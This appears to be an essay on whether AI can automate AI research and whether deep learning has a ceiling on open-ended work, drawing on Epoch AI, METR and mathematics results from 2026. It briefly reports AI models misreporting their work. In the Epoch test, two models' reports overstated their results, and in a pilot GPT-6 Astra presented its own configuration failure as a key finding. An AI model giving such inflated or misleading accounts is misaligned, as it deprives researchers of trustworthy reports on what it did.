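In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) directly tested one part of AI research. They asked AI agents to invent a technique that matched Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper that introduced the method, and could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

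GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the human technique, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't match the technique's full gain, even with prior knowledge of it.

This is compatible with METR's report, because AI can speed researchers up a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the best ideas. But it is evidence against a superhuman AI researcher arriving in the next few months, and it suggests that choosing what to try could become a bottleneck. If that choice makes up 10% of the work and AI speeds up only the rest, research can never go more than ten times as fast. The test compares AI with just one human invention, a successful one, so repeating it with other techniques would show how general the weakness is.

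### How short a generation can get

Ord argues that even if the loop becomes strong enough, growth towards infinity at a fixed date would be hard to achieve, because improvements arrive in steps. Researchers, human or artificial, have to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

With a fixed generation time, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite. It can still grow faster than exponentially if each cycle multiplies capability by more than the last one did. Capability can reach infinity only if the cycles shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Halving each cycle, as in Solomonoff's thought experiment, is fast enough, but cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on are not,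 because their total length grows without limit.

In practice, each generation takes some minimum time, since a training run lasts weeks or months and new chips take time to manufacture. Suppose each generation doubles capability, and the cycle shortens from eight months to four, then two, then one, and stays at one month from then on. Capability rises 16-fold in the first 15 months, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. A hyperbola fitted to those four generations would reach infinity at month 16, but capability would actually grow exponentially from month 15, doubling every month.

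Ord's argument rules out very little over the next few years, since it still allows a dramatic 16-fold rise in 15 months. But it shows how an explosion can end even if researchers still have new ideas. The result can also be an S-curve if capability itself has an upper limit.

### If one input stalls

A stall in compute growth would best distinguish the competing views. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* predicts that time horizons would stop growing too. If algorithms instead contribute 46% of the growth and are unaffected by the stall, as in Tadepalli's earlier estimate, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 8. Forethought's argument implies that progress could keep accelerating on existing hardware if AI had already taken over the research. If progress is logarithmic, it would resume as soon as compute grew again, whereas more compute would not improve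 a technique that had reached its ceiling.

If money ran short, compute would keep growing, but more slowly, because hardware would still get cheaper. People who compare AI with fusion would expect a worse outcome, in which investors leave and the next generation of models arrives many years late. AI companies' revenue makes that less likely, but a company that has committed to spend 13 times its current annual revenue could be forced to cut back quickly.

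Running out of new human text should harm the exponential trend in METR's tasks least, because programs can mark the answers. In Ge and colleagues' two-factor account, base models would level off without new text, and all further growth would have to come from reasoning. If reinforcement learning then reached its own limit, as *METR Time Horizons* predicts it will once it uses a sizeable share of compute, both sources of growth would fade at about the same time.

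The AI Futures Project's forecast depends most on AI's contribution to research. If that contribution stopped increasing, Anthropic's faster pace would be hard to sustain, because new ideas would keep getting harder to find while the human workforce grew at its old rate. Naam's view implies roughly this outcome, in which progress continues only as fast as companies can add resources. By the end of 2027, either AI systems should be doing most of the research at the leading companies, or there should be clear evidence that the feedback loop was weaker than it looked in November 2026.

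## Whether deep learning has a ceiling of its own

AI could stall even with unlimited chips, money and text if deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, has limits of its own. Few prominent sceptics in late 2026 predict a general halt. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and so does Naam. Their doubts concern work that cannot be graded automatically, where progress could level off even while scores in coding and mathematics keep rising.

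### Why the method might have a ceiling

One argument for a ceiling is that reinforcement learning works poorly on tasks where attempts can't be graded. Suppose a model has the right idea once in every thousand attempts. If a program can identify that idea, 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance of producing it at least once, and training can then make such ideas more frequent. Without a way to identify it, the user gets a bad idea 999 times out of 1,000, and the good one can't be singled out for reward in training. The model's skill at such work might then stay close to the level it reached by imitating human text.

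Models also need far more data than people do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt and colleagues, 2023) notes that children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words. Llama 3 trained on roughly 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. More money can't always buy the extra data, because some skills, such as knowing when to abandon a research programme, have few recorded examples. The comparison with children is somewhat unfair, though, since Llama 3 learned far more than one language and children also learn from what they see and touch.

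A third argument is that models recombine existing ideas without finding new ones. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender helped popularise it in 2021 with the phrase "stochastic parrots", which describes systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (2026), an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, they argue that AI's recent mathematical results were less novel than they looked.

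Some critics see limits in language models rather than in deep learning as a whole. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, and he left Meta in late 2025 to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Those systems would also be neural networks, so LeCun could be right about language models even if deep learning has no ceiling.

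### METR's judgement tasks

In 2026, METR found that models were getting better at hard software tasks but still made poor research decisions. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, which solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1 using a task that involves doing open-ended research and writing a report, and a benchmark of conceptual argument.

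METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Yet Newsroom America reports that the grades for such designs had risen to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Presumably a design can barely pass and still be of no use to a researcher.

The number of useful designs can stay at zero while quality improves, just as fusion plants' electricity sales can, so the rising grades are more informative than the count. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

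### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks from Epoch AI's own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these results if a person had submitted it.

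The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

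None of the six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

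The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This supports the argument for a ceiling, because developers want to use models to grade work that no program can grade, and a model that can't recognise better work than its own would give poor feedback for training.

Other results look more like a lag. Between the two rounds, the average for Anthropic's best model rose from 65% to 82%, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. The comparison is rough because the tasks or the grading may have changed. Hong and colleagues also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay near 65% for years while AI takes over more of the work.

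### Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google

Naam estimated the time horizons of OpenAI's and Google's models from their ECI scores and compared them with the horizons the companies reported for their own work. At 80% success, the gaps were 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the latest doubling time. If real work trails the tests by 18 months, it will catch up with today's test results in early 2028. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would make that estimate too optimistic.

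Naam's essay ends with responses to three objections. One is that the ECI may be the wrong index, since a model can be stronger in mathematics than in software, or the reverse. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). If 5 points correspond to one doubling, using the software score instead of the overall score would shorten the model's estimated horizon by about a quarter, reducing a 33-fold gap to a 25-fold one. The overall score would have to be 25 points too high to account for the whole gap, and the software score is only 2 points lower, so this objection explains only a small part of it.

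Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could make Naam's figures a poor guide to the best AI in use, but it can't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse inside OpenAI than their scores imply. Fable 5.1 was also only 3 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra in software, enough for a horizon about 1.5 times as long. Anthropic could have a larger lead in its internal work, but Naam complains that it has not published comparable data.

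The objection about impossible tasks is much stronger. An employee may ask for something that nobody could do with the information given, and METR tries to remove such cases from its tests. In January it dropped 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing or the scoring was faulty.

Even a modest share of impossible tasks can shorten an 80% horizon dramatically. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an AI has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it can do that only on shorter tasks. METR's original finding that the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon gives the steepness of the curve. If q is the share of impossible tasks, the measured 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of

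(0.2 / (0.2 − q))^1.16

| Impossible tasks | Success needed on the rest | The 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1 |
| 10% | 89% | 2.2 |
| 15% | 94% | 5 |
| 19% | 99% | 32 |
| 20% | 100% | No horizon left |

If 19% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, that alone would explain almost the whole gap. If 10% were, a gap of about 15 would remain. This assumes that impossible tasks are equally common at every length and that METR's curve also describes OpenAI's work. Comparing horizons at 50% success would help test this explanation, because making 19% of tasks impossible would shorten those horizons by a factor of only 1.7. If the gap is still about 30 at 50% success, impossible tasks are not the main cause.

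Everyone agrees that there is some gap. METR describes its own tasks as cleaner than real work and says AI agents do worse on messier ones. OpenAI has reported the same about tasks its employees assign. The dispute is over how much of the gap reflects a lack of ability, and whether the gap will close.

### The "growing chasm"

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose results are easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They object that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks. Their project, CRUX, gives agents long, messy assignments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both resulting papers.

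This is good evidence of a chasm between verifiable and open-ended tasks, but weak evidence that it is growing. Two rejections at one date can't show a trend. Researchers also measure progress on verifiable tasks in hours of human work and progress on open-ended tasks by experts' verdicts, so nobody can calculate which has improved more. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models, which would at least show whether the verdicts are changing.

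### Earlier announcements of a wall

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that larger networks would remain unreliable and that AI needed to combine them with symbolic reasoning, which works by explicit rules. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and the longest time horizon has since grown almost 700-fold. Marcus was wrong about the pace of progress, but he had a point about symbolic reasoning, since many of the later gains came from training networks using programs that check their answers by explicit rules.

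The next announcement came from within the industry in November 2024, when Reuters reported Sutskever's view that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. AI kept improving because reasoning models had arrived two months earlier. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum comment on a METR analysis of OpenAI's data, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then succeeded around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time.

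METR's chart of OpenAI's pre-training results shows a jump at about that date. gw tentatively attributes it to OpenAI fixing its training problems, applying two years of ordinary human research and using computing power that it had been unable to exploit. gw thinks this is more likely than AI having begun to speed up its own development. If gw is right, the plateau people saw in 2024 was real but was not a limit of the method.

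Two failed predictions don't prove that every later one will fail, and both concerned progress in general. The current argument is about open-ended work, where there is much less of a record. Mowshowitz reports that METR did not see the strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that one would expect near a ceiling. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that a doubling of the pace without a compute bottleneck rules out the most pessimistic economic models, though a bottleneck could still appear later. But METR measured that pace on well-specified tasks rather than open-ended ones, so progress in research judgement could be slower.

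### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Mathematics provides the best evidence against a ceiling on new ideas. In September OpenAI published its proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, equivalent to a century of work for a single agent. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

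Gebru and Bender's objection fits some of the results better than others. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. AI-assisted searches found elliptic curves with record numbers of independent rational solutions, but Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that the searches used a technique from 2006.

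Another result from November is harder to dismiss. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Critics could still reply that these ideas recombine older ones, as most human proofs do, but unless they say how much novelty would be enough, no result could count against their view.

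The results are weaker evidence about work that nobody can check. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, so thousands of agents can try unlikely ideas and keep the few that work. People had also chosen the famous problems and stated them precisely beforehand. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

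A clear score is not always enough either. The agents that Epoch AI asked to invent a training method could measure their success, but they achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain. One likely reason is that testing a training method requires an experiment, which takes more computing time than verifying a proof, so agents can try far fewer ideas that fail.

The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that neural networks can't find new ideas. They don't show whether AI can learn to choose good research questions or to recognise a good idea when checking it takes months.

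### How to tell a ceiling from a lag

A single round of tests can't show whether deep learning has a ceiling on open-ended work or is only lagging there, because models would score worse on open-ended work than on checkable work in either case. Results from several generations of models would show whether scores on open-ended work level off or keep rising.

| Test | Result that would suggest a lag | Result that would suggest a ceiling |
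|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, about 12 minutes in September 2026 | Six or seven hours by early 2028 | Still under an hour, although METR's horizons keep doubling |
| METR's evaluation-design task | Researchers start using some of the designs | Grades stay at "borderline" |
| Epoch AI's staff work | Epoch AI hands over planning and design tasks as well as simple charts | Models pass only the clearly defined tasks |
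| Inventing a training method | Agents match a human method they have never seen | More experiments bring no better ideas |

A plateau would be evidence of a ceiling only if compute and research effort were still growing, because otherwise a shortage of resources could explain it. The plateau would also have to last longer than the two years in which OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pre-training.

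Even a long plateau might reflect the limits of one training method rather than of deep learning as a whole. If developers found a reliable way to reward good judgement, models could start improving at open-ended work again, much as reasoning training restarted progress when pre-training had stalled.
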